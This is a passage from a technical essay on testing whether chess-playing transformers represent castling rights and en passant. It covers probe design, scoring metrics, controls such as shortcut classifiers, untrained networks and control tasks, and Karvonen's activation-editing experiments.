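Storing the activations takes little space. The 10,000 human test games of Walker and Lyons contain about 690,000 plies. One activation per ply, with 512 numbers per activation (the width of Karvonen's networks) and four bytes per number, takes about 1.4 gigabytes per layer.

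Karvonen fitted his probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, all of them absent from the network's own training data. For each square and layer, the probe is:

`P = softmax(A · W)`

Here `A` is the layer's activation, a list of 512 numbers, and `W` is a 512 × 13 table of weights. Multiplying them gives 13 scores, one for each possible content of the square. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the probe gives to the square's correct content. Each square has its own table, so a board needs 64 of them.

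### Outputs for castling rights and en passant

A castling right is a yes-or-no fact, so one list of 512 weights `w` and a constant `b` are enough:

`p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A · w + b)))`

The probe needs four of these outputs, for White and Black on each side of the board. En passant needs a single output with nine options, because at most one file can have an en passant square at a time:

`P = softmax(A · V + c)`

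`V` has 512 × 9 weights, and `c` has nine constants. The nine options are "none" and the files a to h. Together, the new outputs have about as many weights as the probe for a single square.

The networks of Walker and Lyons have the same outputs for these facts. Their loss weights all 75 labels equally, so the four castling labels make up about 5% of the total weight and the en passant file about 1%. This weighting can affect their networks because all the outputs share the layers beneath them, but it makes no difference to a probe on a frozen network, where each classifier has its own weights.

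What does matter is the balance between the answers to a single question. If only 0.2% of positions allow an en passant capture, a probe can reach a low loss by answering "none" nearly everywhere. The usual remedy is to multiply the loss on each position by a weight that is larger for rarer answers:

weight of a class = number of positions ÷ (number of classes × positions in that class)

If en passant captures are spread evenly over the eight files, each file accounts for 0.025% of positions. Each file's class weight is then about 444, against 0.11 for "none", so one position with a capture on the d-file counts as much as 4,000 without a capture. A sample of 690,000 positions would contain only about 170 examples for each file, and a probe with 512 weights per file could memorise them. It would be better to replay many more games, keep every position with an en passant capture and discard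 most of the others.

Training with these weights also makes the probe behave as if all nine answers were equally common, so it will report captures too often in ordinary games. The researcher can correct this by raising the probability required for a "yes", using the second set of games to choose the threshold.

Class weights do not solve the hard cases in castling. They weight all "no" positions equally, and in most of those the king or rook is off its starting square. A probe trained on ordinary games can therefore reach a low loss without using the information that separates the hard cases, even if the activations contain it. A fair test needs a training set with many hard cases.

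### Where to read, and what to call the pieces

The best layer to probe differs between networks and between facts. Karvonen's board probes were most accurate at layer 6 of the 8-layer network, but did not reach comparable accuracy in the 16-layer network until layer 12. His probe for the players' skill did best at the final layer. Probes for castling rights could do best at a different layer, perhaps earlier than the board probes in a UCI network, where the move text reveals castling rights more directly. Testing for castling rights only at the best layer for pieces could therefore underestimate how well the activations encode them.

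Karvonen reads positions with White to move at the period after each move number, and positions with Black to move at the space after White's move. Reading at both points covers en passant chances for both sides. En passant labels need exact alignment because a chance to capture lasts for only one ply. If the labels are off by one move, nearly every en passant "yes" will be wrong, while the castling labels will barely change.

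In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer network on UCI moves. They fitted 13-class probes to its activations at the last five tokens of each game, to cover every stage of writing a move. Sampling only the end of each game works for pieces but would work poorly for castling rights. Most players have castled or moved their king by then, so few of the sampled positions would have any castling rights left.

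Whether pieces are labelled by colour or as "mine" and "yours" matters only if one probe has to cover both players' turns. When it is always White's turn, "my rook" and "White's rook" are the same label. Karvonen trained a linear probe on positions from every move with the labels "white" and "black", and it classified only 86% of squares correctly. His main results come from two groups of probes, one for White's turns and one for Black's.

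A single castling probe for all positions should probably predict whether the player to move has the kingside right, rather than whether White has it. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, a later study of Karvonen's 8-layer network by him and colleagues, gives some indirect support for this. It found that interpretable features typically describe the position from the point of view of the player to move. Training separate probes for White's and Black's turns avoids the choice but halves the number of examples for each.

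A linear probe is the better starting point because it can do little computation of its own. But its failure doesn't show that the information is missing, as the first Othello experiments demonstrate. If a linear probe fails on castling rights, the next step is to try the other labelling and then a small nonlinear probe. If the nonlinear probe succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because the probe could have worked out castling rights itself by combining several simpler facts.

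### Scoring the probe

As with castling, plain accuracy can rank a useless en passant probe above a useful one. In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 positions, 20 allow an en passant capture. A probe that always answers "no" is 99.8% accurate, while a probe that finds 19 of the 20 captures but wrongly reports a capture in 100 other positions is 98.99% accurate.

| Score | Always "no" | Second probe |
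|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 97% |
| Recall | 0% | 95% |
| Precision | undefined | 16% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on "yes" positions and on "no" positions. Recall is the share of real captures that the probe finds, and precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. The second probe has clearly learned something about en passant, but five out of six of its "yes" answers are wrong. Balanced accuracy alone would not show this, so precision is worth reporting too. Many papers combine precision and recall into one number, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The second probe's F1 is 0.27.

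A per-square score makes a probe's reconstruction of the board look better than it is. Karvonen reports in his blog post that a probe classified 99.2% of squares correctly on a 16-layer network trained on games played by Stockfish. (His better-known figure of 99.6% is for a network trained on human games.) If errors on different squares were independent, the chance of getting all 64 right would be 0.992^64, or about 0.60, so about four boards in ten would contain at least one mistake.

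Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A probe that misses a knight's move will leave the knight on its old square and show the new one as empty, which makes two errors. If errors always came in such pairs, about 77% of boards would be fully correct. Without any assumption about how errors cluster, an average of 0.51 wrong squares per board is consistent with as few as 49% perfect boards, if each imperfect board has one error, or as many as 99.2%, if each imperfect board has every square wrong. Finding the actual share requires counting the perfect boards, which takes seconds if the probe's answers have been stored.

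A probe can predict all 64 squares correctly but get a castling right wrong. The strictest score therefore counts a position as correct only if the squares, the four castling rights and the en passant file are all correct.

### What Karvonen's probe labelled

Karvonen's figures for the board remain the natural baseline:

| Network | Squares correct, trained | Squares correct, random weights |
|---|---|---|
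| 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% |

The last column is for untrained networks of the same design. They reach 75% partly because many squares are easy to predict. Half the board is empty at the start and more of it empties later, and early in the game most pieces are still on their starting squares. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* shows how much such squares can raise a score. Leaving out pieces on their starting squares lowered the score of a method other than a linear probe, applied to a layer that contains little information about the board, from 0.52 to 0.01. Leaving out both those pieces and empty squares lowered the F1 of the paper's linear probe only from 0.99 to 0.98.

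For the 16-layer network, each of the 13 classes had an F1 of at least 0.983, so the average doesn't hide a piece that the probe usually misses. One set of probes covers the squares and another covers the players' skill, but none covers castling rights or en passant.

Yet the blog post says that the network learns a diverse set of rules, including castling and en passant. This may well be true, but the post's probes did not test it, so the evidence for these two rules can only be the network's moves, 99.8% of which were legal. That evidence is weak because a network that never captured en passant would score just as well, and one that ignored lost castling rights would make an illegal move only when it tried to castle in one of the rare positions where this matters.

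Probe scores also don't show how the network computes the board. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, a 2025 workshop paper by Mei, proposes an algorithm by which a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN games does this. Explaining how the network computes the board would not automatically explain castling rights, because the board doesn't show whether a rook has moved and returned. The network must either keep a separate record of those moves or find them again in the earlier text.

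Such a record could exist even though Davis and colleagues conclude from a statistical analysis that their network's activations depend on the position, meaning the arrangement of the pieces, and not on the path that led to it. If this were exactly true, the activations would be identical in both games of a matched pair, and no probe could tell in which game White had lost the right to castle. But a statistical result can hold closely while the activations still differ slightly, and a castling probe needs them to differ along only one direction in the network's 768-dimensional activation space.

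### Probes that did label castling and en passant

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* comes closest to the test described here. It fits linear probes to layer 6 of the 8-layer network for chess facts that include castling rights and legal en passant captures. All the labels describe White, because the paper uses activations only from White's turns.

| Fact | F1, trained network | F1, random weights |
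|---|---|---|
| White can still castle on at least one side | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| White has the kingside right | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| White has the queenside right | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| White has a legal en passant capture | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The castling scores are weaker evidence of what the model has learned than the en passant score, even though they look perfect, because a probe on a network with random weights already reaches an F1 of 0.89 for castling. According to the paper, such scores can be high when a fact correlates with the move number or with patterns in the text, such as the characters that record castling.

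A score of 1.00 also does not mean that the probe can handle the hard cases. Suppose White has kept the kingside right in 4,960 positions and has lost it in 40 where the king and rook are both at home. A guess based only on whether those two pieces are at home is wrong in all 40, but its F1 is 0.996, which rounds to 1.00. More generally, the guess's F1 rounds to 1.00 whenever such cases are less than about 1% as common as positions in which White has the right. The study gives no separate score for them, so its castling result is compatible with a network that tracks the right or one that tracks only the pieces.

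The en passant result is harder to dismiss, because legal captures are rare, the probe on random weights found none of them, and an F1 of 0.96 requires both high precision and high recall. But the probe could still be detecting only that a Black pawn has just landed beside a White pawn, and not where it started. This shortcut would give the right answer after every double step and the wrong one only after a single step that lands beside a White pawn. The published score doesn't show how often the test games contained such single steps.

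In the same table, linear probes did much worse on facts such as forks (0.68) and pins (0.67). The paper says this suggests that the network does not represent these facts linearly, and that further experiments are needed to determine whether it represents them at all.

### Searching for a feature that matches a rule

To train a probe, a researcher starts with a label and searches the activations for a direction that matches it. The researcher can also first split the activations into many features without using labels, and then check whether one of them is active exactly when a rule's condition is met.

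The most common tool for the first step is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few features out of a large set. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* trained over 500 of these on the chess network. It treated each feature as a yes-or-no detector that is on when the feature's strength exceeds a set fraction of its maximum, and took the best F1 that any single feature achieved for each fact.

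For legal en passant captures, the best feature scored 0.90, compared with 0.06 on random weights. One feature was interpreted, by inspection, as "en passant available". In the example game, White's pawn moves from c2 to c4 on move 23 and lands beside a Black pawn on b4, which could capture it.

For the kingside castling right, the best feature had an F1 of 0.81, against 0.65 on random weights. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because a feature that is active in every position also gets a fairly high F1 when the right is often present. If White had the right in 48% of positions, such a feature would score 0.65.

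Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied a related method to BT4, a 15-layer Leela network. They extracted features from the computations of each layer instead of from its stored activations. For some of the features they could interpret, they wrote a rule in chess terms. They measured how often squares where the feature was active satisfied the rule (precision), and how often the feature was active on squares that satisfied the rule (recall). They counted a feature as active if it exceeded 10% of its maximum strength.

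| The feature is active on a square if | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| it contains an opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| a pawn can capture an opponent's piece there | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| it is next to the player's own king | 100% | 54.9% |
| the queens can be exchanged there | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| a check there will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

High precision with low recall means the feature is active only in some of the situations the rule describes. The paper attributes this to its rules being coarser than the features, since the network may use several features for what a chess player would call one idea. Such a feature can be evidence that the network distinguishes part of a rule's condition, but it can't be used in place of the whole condition.

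None of the 21 features in their list concerns castling or en passant, but BT4 may still have such features, because the list is a selection from nearly half a million. Two of the listed rules describe king moves and pawn captures but would miss these special moves. The king rule covers only the neighbouring squares, while castling takes the king two squares away. The pawn rule requires an opponent's piece on the square where the pawn lands, which is empty in an en passant capture. If the corresponding feature were active for one of these moves, the check would count a meaningful response as an error.

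Lin and colleagues could search their existing features for ones that match castling rights or en passant. A match for en passant would be more informative, because BT4 has to derive it from earlier boards, while a match for castling rights might only reflect the flags in its input. Either search would need a final test on new games, because at least one of the half a million features may fit a few dozen rare positions by chance.

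## Controls that separate rule knowledge from pattern matching

A probe for White's kingside castling right can be correct in 99% of positions even if the network keeps no record of the right. The placement of the pieces may be enough to predict nearly all the answers. The network may only pass along the text of the game, leaving the probe to work out the castling right from it, or the probe may have memorised arbitrary answers during its own training. The probe may also detect only one way of losing the right, such as a rook move to g1, and miss all the others. Each of these explanations needs a different control.

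### Shortcut classifiers

A researcher can find out how much of a probe's score comes from easy clues by training the same kind of classifier on those clues alone. In chess, the clues would be the piece placement, the ply number and the last move. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses this control outside chess, comparing its probes with classifiers that receive only the length of a prompt or its special tokens.

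Even a linear classifier can predict White's kingside castling right from the board. It adds 1 if White's king is on e1 and 1 if a White rook is on h1, and outputs "yes" when the total is above 1.5. A probe has to outperform this classifier before its score is evidence of anything more than piece placement.

For en passant, the result depends on how the last move is written. A shortcut classifier given `d7d5` in UCI and a Black pawn on d5 will get every en passant square right under the standard FEN convention, so no probe can beat it. A classifier given only `d5`, as in PGN, will sometimes mistake a single step for a double step, so a probe could do better.

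Subtracting the shortcut's score from the probe's can mislead, because the difference can be negative even when the activations contain exactly the information the shortcut lacks. In the invented sample of 10,000 positions used earlier, the king or rook is away from home in 5,000, both are at home and White has the right in 4,900, and the other 100 are hard cases. Suppose that the activations contain a flag that is on only in the hard cases, and nothing about where the pieces stand. A probe then does best by answering "no" every time, which is correct in 51% of positions. The shortcut scores 99%, so the difference is −48 points.

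Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both inputs:

`gain = Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])`

Here `B` is the shortcut's input, `φ` is the activation, `0` is a list of zeros that replaces the activation, and `Perf` is performance on new data. In the example, the gain is 100% − 99%, or one percentage point. It is small only because hard cases are rare. On the hard cases alone, accuracy rises from 0% to 100%.

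Measuring loss in bits shows the gain more clearly. A classifier's loss on a position is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives the correct answer. If it uses only the fact that White has the right in 49% of positions, its total loss over the sample is about 9,997 bits. Adding whether the king and rook are at home reduces this to about 707 bits, all from the 5,000 positions where both are at home, since White has lost the right in 2% of them. Adding the flag as well reduces the loss to zero.

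Conditioning on a baseline can also change which layer looks best. In the language model RoBERTa, subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the input embeddings instead and found that only the information already available from those embeddings fades. The same could happen in a chess model if piece placement becomes harder to decode in late layers while a record of the rook's moves stays decodable.

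The meaning of the gain depends on what goes into `B`. A classifier that receives every move could be perfect, because its input would include any return to h1 or e1, and no probe could improve on it. Text baselines are strong elsewhere too. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the probes did not beat a classifier based on the words of the scenario in every model and layer. Beating a shortcut that receives only the placement, the ply number and the last move supports the more modest claim that the activations contain information from earlier in the game.

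### Untrained copies of the network

That claim is still not evidence of learning, because a network with random weights also carries information from earlier in the game. In a transformer, each activation mixes in information from the tokens before it, and with random weights the mixture is roughly an average. A linear probe can use this average to estimate how often each token has occurred. In a UCI network with one token per square, the counts of e1 and h1 are enough to determine White's kingside castling right, so a probe on an untrained copy could score very well.

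The control is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, using the same positions, and to plot both scores layer by layer. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this for a version of Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a much smaller version doesn't. Their probe predicted which square the player would move to after the opponent's reply. On the trained network, its accuracy mostly rose through the layers and peaked after layer 12 of 15.

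| Fact | Best score, trained | Best score, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Landing square of the player's following move (Jenner and colleagues) | 92% | 15% |
| Whether a player is rated below 1550 or above 2050 (Karvonen, 16 layers) | 90.5% | 69.3% |

A uniform guess among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time, and the probe does better than that even on the untrained Leela. But its accuracy is 77 percentage points higher on the trained network, which is hard to explain unless training produced most of what the probe finds.

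The same network would give a very different result for castling rights, which it receives as input. Random weights don't usually destroy such a simple signal, so the trained and untrained copies should both score near 100%. En passant can't be tested on this version because Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to work without the earlier boards.

Comparing the trained and untrained networks at a single layer is risky, because the untrained network's probe scores may also change with depth. Karvonen found that his skill probes became more accurate in the deeper layers of the random networks, and he could not explain why. Repeating the probe training also makes sense. Jenner and colleagues trained each probe five times, and differences between those runs accounted for most of the uncertainty in the random network's results.

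*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to photographs in a dead salmon. It recommends comparing every finding with a randomised network, but calls this a low bar. It also lists milder kinds of randomisation that answer narrower questions. For instance, randomising a single block of layers could show whether the castling result depends on what that block learned. Testing a partly trained network could show whether the castling record appears before or after the network plays mostly legal moves.

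Searches for individual features also need an untrained network as a control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and random networks, then scored written explanations of the features by how well they predicted when each feature was active. The random networks' scores were broadly closer to the trained networks' scores than to those of a control designed to perform at chance. A feature that matches castling rights should therefore be compared with the best-matching feature in an untrained copy of the model.

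### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that does better on the trained network may still owe part of its score to its own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity with labels that have no meaning. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used the same label wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict such labels only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They then defined:

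`selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task`

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the meaningless one. Selectivity also separated two networks that accuracy could not. A linear probe scored 96.6% on the second layer of the language model ELMo, with a selectivity of 31.4, and 96.3% on an untrained alternative, with a selectivity of 20.6.

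For chess, a researcher could take the piece placement from the FEN line, add a fixed random string, apply a hash function and use the last bit of the hash as the label. The label is arbitrary but depends only on the placement, so both games of a matched pair get the same label even though their castling labels differ.

This version has a weakness, because most chess placements after the opening never recur. According to Hewitt and Liang, accuracy on a control task can't exceed the share of test items seen in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If 14.7% of the test placements also occur in training, as in the data of Ruoss and colleagues, the ceiling is 14.7% + 0.5 × 85.3%, or about 57%, so every probe will look selective. Hashing something that recurs often, such as the contents of White's first rank, would be better. The researcher can also match the share of "yes" labels to that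 of the real task, so the two tasks are equally easy to guess.

Another control accounts for the ply number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among items at the same position in a sequence. In chess this would mean shuffling the castling labels among positions with the same ply number. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn that castling rights become rarer as games go on, but not which players have lost them. If a probe trained on the real labels does better, it must be using something other than the ply number.

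Selectivity is hard to interpret when accuracy on the real task is near 100%. If control accuracy is 80%, improving a probe from 99% to 99.8% removes four fifths of its errors but raises selectivity only from 19 to 19.8 percentage points. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) instead uses 1 − (error on the real task ÷ error on the control task), which rises from 0.95 to 0.99 in this example.

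Low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe learned the task by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task even though other tests suggested it was the most selective one. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain the information behind random labels. Likewise, in chess, if a network represents White's first rank very precisely, the hashed labels will be easier for a probe to learn, and its selectivity will fall even if it didn't learn the real task by itself.

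### Description length, and how simple a probe should be

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. Imagine sending the castling labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total length in bits is:

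`L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)`

The first block has `t₁` labels, each with `K` possible values, and `pᵢ` is the probability from the probe trained on the first `i` blocks. The code is short if the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, and long if it has to memorise many individual cases.

On ELMo's input layer, a nonlinear probe scored 96.3% on random labels and 93.7% on real parts of speech, so accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order. The code lengths were 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones. Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another experiment, a probe identified parts of speech with 97.8% accuracy on a trained layer and 95.7% on a random one, but the code was about 50% longer for the random layer.

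Matched pairs give the method a baseline in chess. A probe that relies only on placement must give the same probability *p* of "yes" to both games in a pair, so encoding their two labels takes −log₂ *p* − log₂(1 − *p*) bits. This is never less than 2 bits, the length of the two labels uncompressed. On 1,000 pairs, a total below 2,000 bits therefore requires information that the placement doesn't contain.

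In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue for always choosing the most accurate probe, however complex, because they define the goal of probing as estimating how much information an activation holds about a property. Every probe gives a lower bound on that amount, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no difference between a representation that encodes the property and a probe that learns the task.

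But the same paper proves that a representation can't hold more information about the property than the original sentence does. For a network that reads moves, the activations can't hold more information about castling rights than the text of the game, which completely determines those rights. An unlimited probe could replay the game from any activations that preserve the text, even if the network is untrained, so its success would not be evidence that the network had applied the rule.

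Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learned the task. They also find that control tasks and the alternative proposed by Pimentel and colleagues lead to very similar choices of probe. Hewitt and colleagues offer what seems the most useful answer for chess. They point out that an encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but a reader needs the key to use it. The type of probe is a hypothesis about the form in which the information is available. A linear probe tests whether the castling right is easy to read from the network's activations, which is the relevant hypothesis if later layers are supposed to use it. A more complex probe is also worth reporting, with its own control scores, but it tests a weaker claim.

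### Testing across causes of loss

A linear probe that passes all these controls could still be responding to one event that often accompanies losing the right to castle. Ordinary test games won't reveal this if players lose the right for the same mix of reasons as in the training games.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found large differences of this kind between probes with nearly the same accuracy. One set of probes was trained to distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, using data in which occupation and gender were strongly correlated. Changing only the gender in a biography moved the score by 9% to 42% of the average gap between the two occupations, depending on the probe. Most of the systematic effect disappeared when the probes were trained on data without the correlation.

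Klein can balance all four combinations of occupation and gender, but castling data can be balanced only in part, because White never has the kingside right when the king or rook is away from home. The researcher should therefore train and test only on positions where both pieces are at home, chosen so that White still has the right in half of them. The researcher can also hold out entire causes of loss, for example by training on rights lost through rook moves and testing on rights lost in other ways.

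A third game covers king moves. Like the rook game and bishop game given earlier, it begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6. It continues 3. Ke2 Nf6 4. Ke1 d6 5. Bc4 Be7 and reaches the same placement after the same number of plies. White keeps the right to castle on either side after the bishop game, only queenside after the rook game, and on neither side after the king game.

Captures need a more elaborate pair, because another rook has to end up on h1:

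- Replacement game: 1. a4 Nf6 2. h4 Nh5 3. Ra3 Ng3 4. e4 Nxh1 5. Rh3 Ng3 6. Rh1 Nh5 7. Bc4 Nf6 8. Nf3 Ng8
- Original-rook game: 1. a4 Nc6 2. h4 Na5 3. e3 Nb3 4. e4 Nxa1 5. Be2 Nb3 6. Bd3 Na5 7. Bc4 Nc6 8. Nf3 Nb8

In both games, a Black knight captures a rook and returns to its home square. In the first, it captures the rook on h1, and White's other rook moves from a1 to h1. In the second, it captures the rook on a1, and the h1 rook never moves. Both games end with the same piece placement, `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/P1B1P2P/5N2/1PPP1PP1/1NBQK2R`, but the FEN castling field is `kq` in the first and `Kkq` in the second, so White can castle immediately only in the second.

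No human would play like this, so a probe might fail because the network no longer tracks the game at all. Running the board probe on the same positions would test for this.

The causes are useful because different shortcuts fail on different ones:

| How White lost the right | Text contains `Rg1` | A White rook moved to h1 | White's king moved to e1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook to g1 and back | yes | yes | no |
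| Rook to h3 and back | no | yes | no |
| King to e2 and back | no | no | yes |
| Rook captured, other rook goes to h1 | no | yes | no |

A probe that detects only `Rg1` fails in three of the four rows. One that detects any rook move to h1 passes the capture test and fails only when the king has moved, so the capture test can't replace the king test. A probe that detects arrivals on both h1 and e1 passes in all four rows. When both pieces are on their home squares, this is equivalent to detecting the castling right, so there is no reason to call it a shortcut.

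A probe's failure on a new cause is harder to interpret than its success. The network might record "White's king has moved" and "the h1 rook has moved or been captured" as two separate facts, which would make sense because the first also settles the queenside right. A probe trained only on rook moves would then learn to read the second record and fail on king moves, even though the network records those too. The next step is to train a probe on all the causes together. If it succeeds on new games, the activations contain the information, but probably as several records.

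### An invented result, control by control

Suppose a team probes a network that reads PGN, using the usual test sample of 10,000 positions, 100 of them hard cases. White lost the castling right through rook moves in 70 of these, king moves in 25 and captures in 5. The training set contains extra hard cases, nearly all from rook moves. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every classifier is correct on the other 9,900 positions.

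| Test | Result | Strongest claim left |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe on new games | 99.6% overall | the network tracks the castling right |
| Shortcut classifier | 99.0% overall; 0 hard cases correct, against 60 for the probe | the activations add information in some hard cases |
| Same probe on an untrained copy | 99.2% overall; 20 hard cases correct | training accounts for only part of that information |
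| Control task, with White's first rank hashed | nonlinear probe 85%, linear probe 58% | the nonlinear probe may have done some of the work |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 99.5% overall; 50 hard cases correct | some of the information is easy to read |
| The linear probe's 50, by cause | 48 of 70 rook moves, 2 of 25 king moves, 0 of 5 captures | the activations often show that the h1 rook left and returned |

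Overall accuracy never falls below 99%, even for the shortcut, so that figure alone would not have revealed any of this. The last claim is still interesting because piece placement alone can't show that a rook has left its square and returned, but it is very different from the first claim. Five captures are too few to support a conclusion, so the team should build more from pairs like the one above.

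The most convincing evidence that the network tracks the castling right would be a linear probe, trained only on rook moves, that gets both games correct in nearly all king and capture pairs. The untrained copy should do little better than guessing on the same pairs. The result should also hold when the right was lost dozens of plies earlier, and in random legal play as well as human games. A probe that needed training examples of every cause could still support the claim that the network contains this information, but not that it stores the right as a single variable.

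Even this would cover only one of the three conditions in the castling rule. Also, no probe score can show whether the network uses its record of the castling right when it chooses a move.

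## Changing the representation to see whether the model uses it

A network can hold information that would improve its moves and still not use it. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studied a chess transformer that imitates players of different ratings. The study froze the network's activations and retrained only the output head, the final step that turns them into a choice of move. The share of positions where the head picked the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8% in the lowest of five rating bands, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% in the highest. So even when the network was imitating weak players, its activations contained enough information for a linear head to find the best move in most positions. Sandmann and colleagues found something similar in Leela, which sometimes reaches the solution to a puzzle in its early layers and discards it later.

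A network could record the castling right without using it to decide whether to castle. A rook that moves to g1 and straight back suggests a weak player, so a record of those moves could help the network predict human play even if it predicts castling only from where the pieces stand. A researcher can test this by editing the activations to change the probe's output for the castling right, then checking whether the probability of castling changes.

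### Adding and subtracting a direction

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so its weights also describe a direction in which the activation can move. Karvonen edits his networks by adding a multiple of that direction at a chosen layer:

`x′ = x + α · p`

The edit changes the activation `x` to `x′ = x + αp`, where `p` is the probe's list of weights for one answer, scaled to length 1, and `α` is the size of the edit. A positive `α` raises the probe's score for that answer and a negative one lowers it. The later layers then compute from `x′`. Erasing White's pawn on c2, for example, means subtracting the "my pawn" direction of the c2 probe.

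The first Othello experiments instead used gradient descent, which adjusts the activation step by step until the probe gives the desired answer. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports near-perfect edits in Othello using linear directions. In chess, Karvonen tried gradient descent and several other methods, and plain subtraction worked best. He describes these attempts in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, the blog post that became his paper.

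The size of the edit matters a great deal. If it is too small, the network makes the same moves as before, and if it is too large, it outputs random characters. Karvonen's best results came from a constant size, 1.5 in the smaller network and 2.0 in the larger. He also tried choosing the size separately for each position, so that the probe's score would land on a target value `t`:

`s = (A · P − t) ÷ (V · P)`

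`A` is the activation, `P` is the probe's direction, `V` is the vector to subtract and `s` is its multiplier. With a target of −10, this was one or two percentage points worse than the constant.

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, set the size relative to the activation:

`x′ = x + η · ‖LayerNorm(x)‖ · u ÷ ‖u‖`

The vector `u` is the probe's direction, and the double bars denote length. LayerNorm is the rescaling step that a transformer applies to an activation before using it. They tried values of `η` from 0 to 2 on 500 games and found that only a narrow range worked. The centre of that range was roughly 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x) at move *x*, which is about 0.56 on the first move and close to 0.30 by the fifth. A value of `η` that works early in the game can therefore be too large later. This matters for castling because the hard cases need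 extra moves, so they tend to come later.

The choice of layer matters just as much. Karvonen edited one layer at a time in his 8-layer network and measured how many moves were legal on the board with the piece removed:

| Layer edited | Legal moves | Compared with no edit (41.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 points |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 points |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 points |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 points |
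| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 points |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 points |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 points |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 points |

Editing the first or second layer is worse than doing nothing, probably because the network has not yet computed the board state there and the direction represents something else. Editing the last layer has almost no effect, since no later layers remain to compute the consequences of the change. If a castling edit failed at one layer, that would be weak evidence that it would fail at others.

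### Erasing a piece

Karvonen's main experiment covers 5,000 positions. In each one, he finds the network's most likely move and erases the piece that makes it, both from a copy of the board and from the activations. The network's input is still the original game. He then samples five moves and checks whether each is legal on the original and the altered board. Erasing a random piece would be a poor test because most of the legal moves would stay legal, and the network might never have moved that piece anyway.

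| Network | Edit | Legal with the piece on the board | Legal without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | none | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | piece erased | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | none | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | piece erased | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The last column alone doesn't prove that the network now treats the square as empty. An edit that merely stopped the network from moving the c2 pawn would also produce a high figure, because nearly all the network's other moves were already legal.

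The column before it helps to rule out a simple ban on moving the pawn, which would not make the network start moving other pieces onto the pawn's square. In the larger network, 92.0% of the moves after the edit were legal without the piece and only 85.4% were legal with it. So at least 6.6% were legal only because the piece was gone, such as a queen moving from d3 to c2, where the pawn had been. In the smaller network the share is at least 8.6%. Before the edit, it was at most 0.2%.

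Karvonen's edits had side effects, though. After he erased the c2 pawn, his probes showed White's other pawns less distinctly. He reports no control experiment using a random direction.

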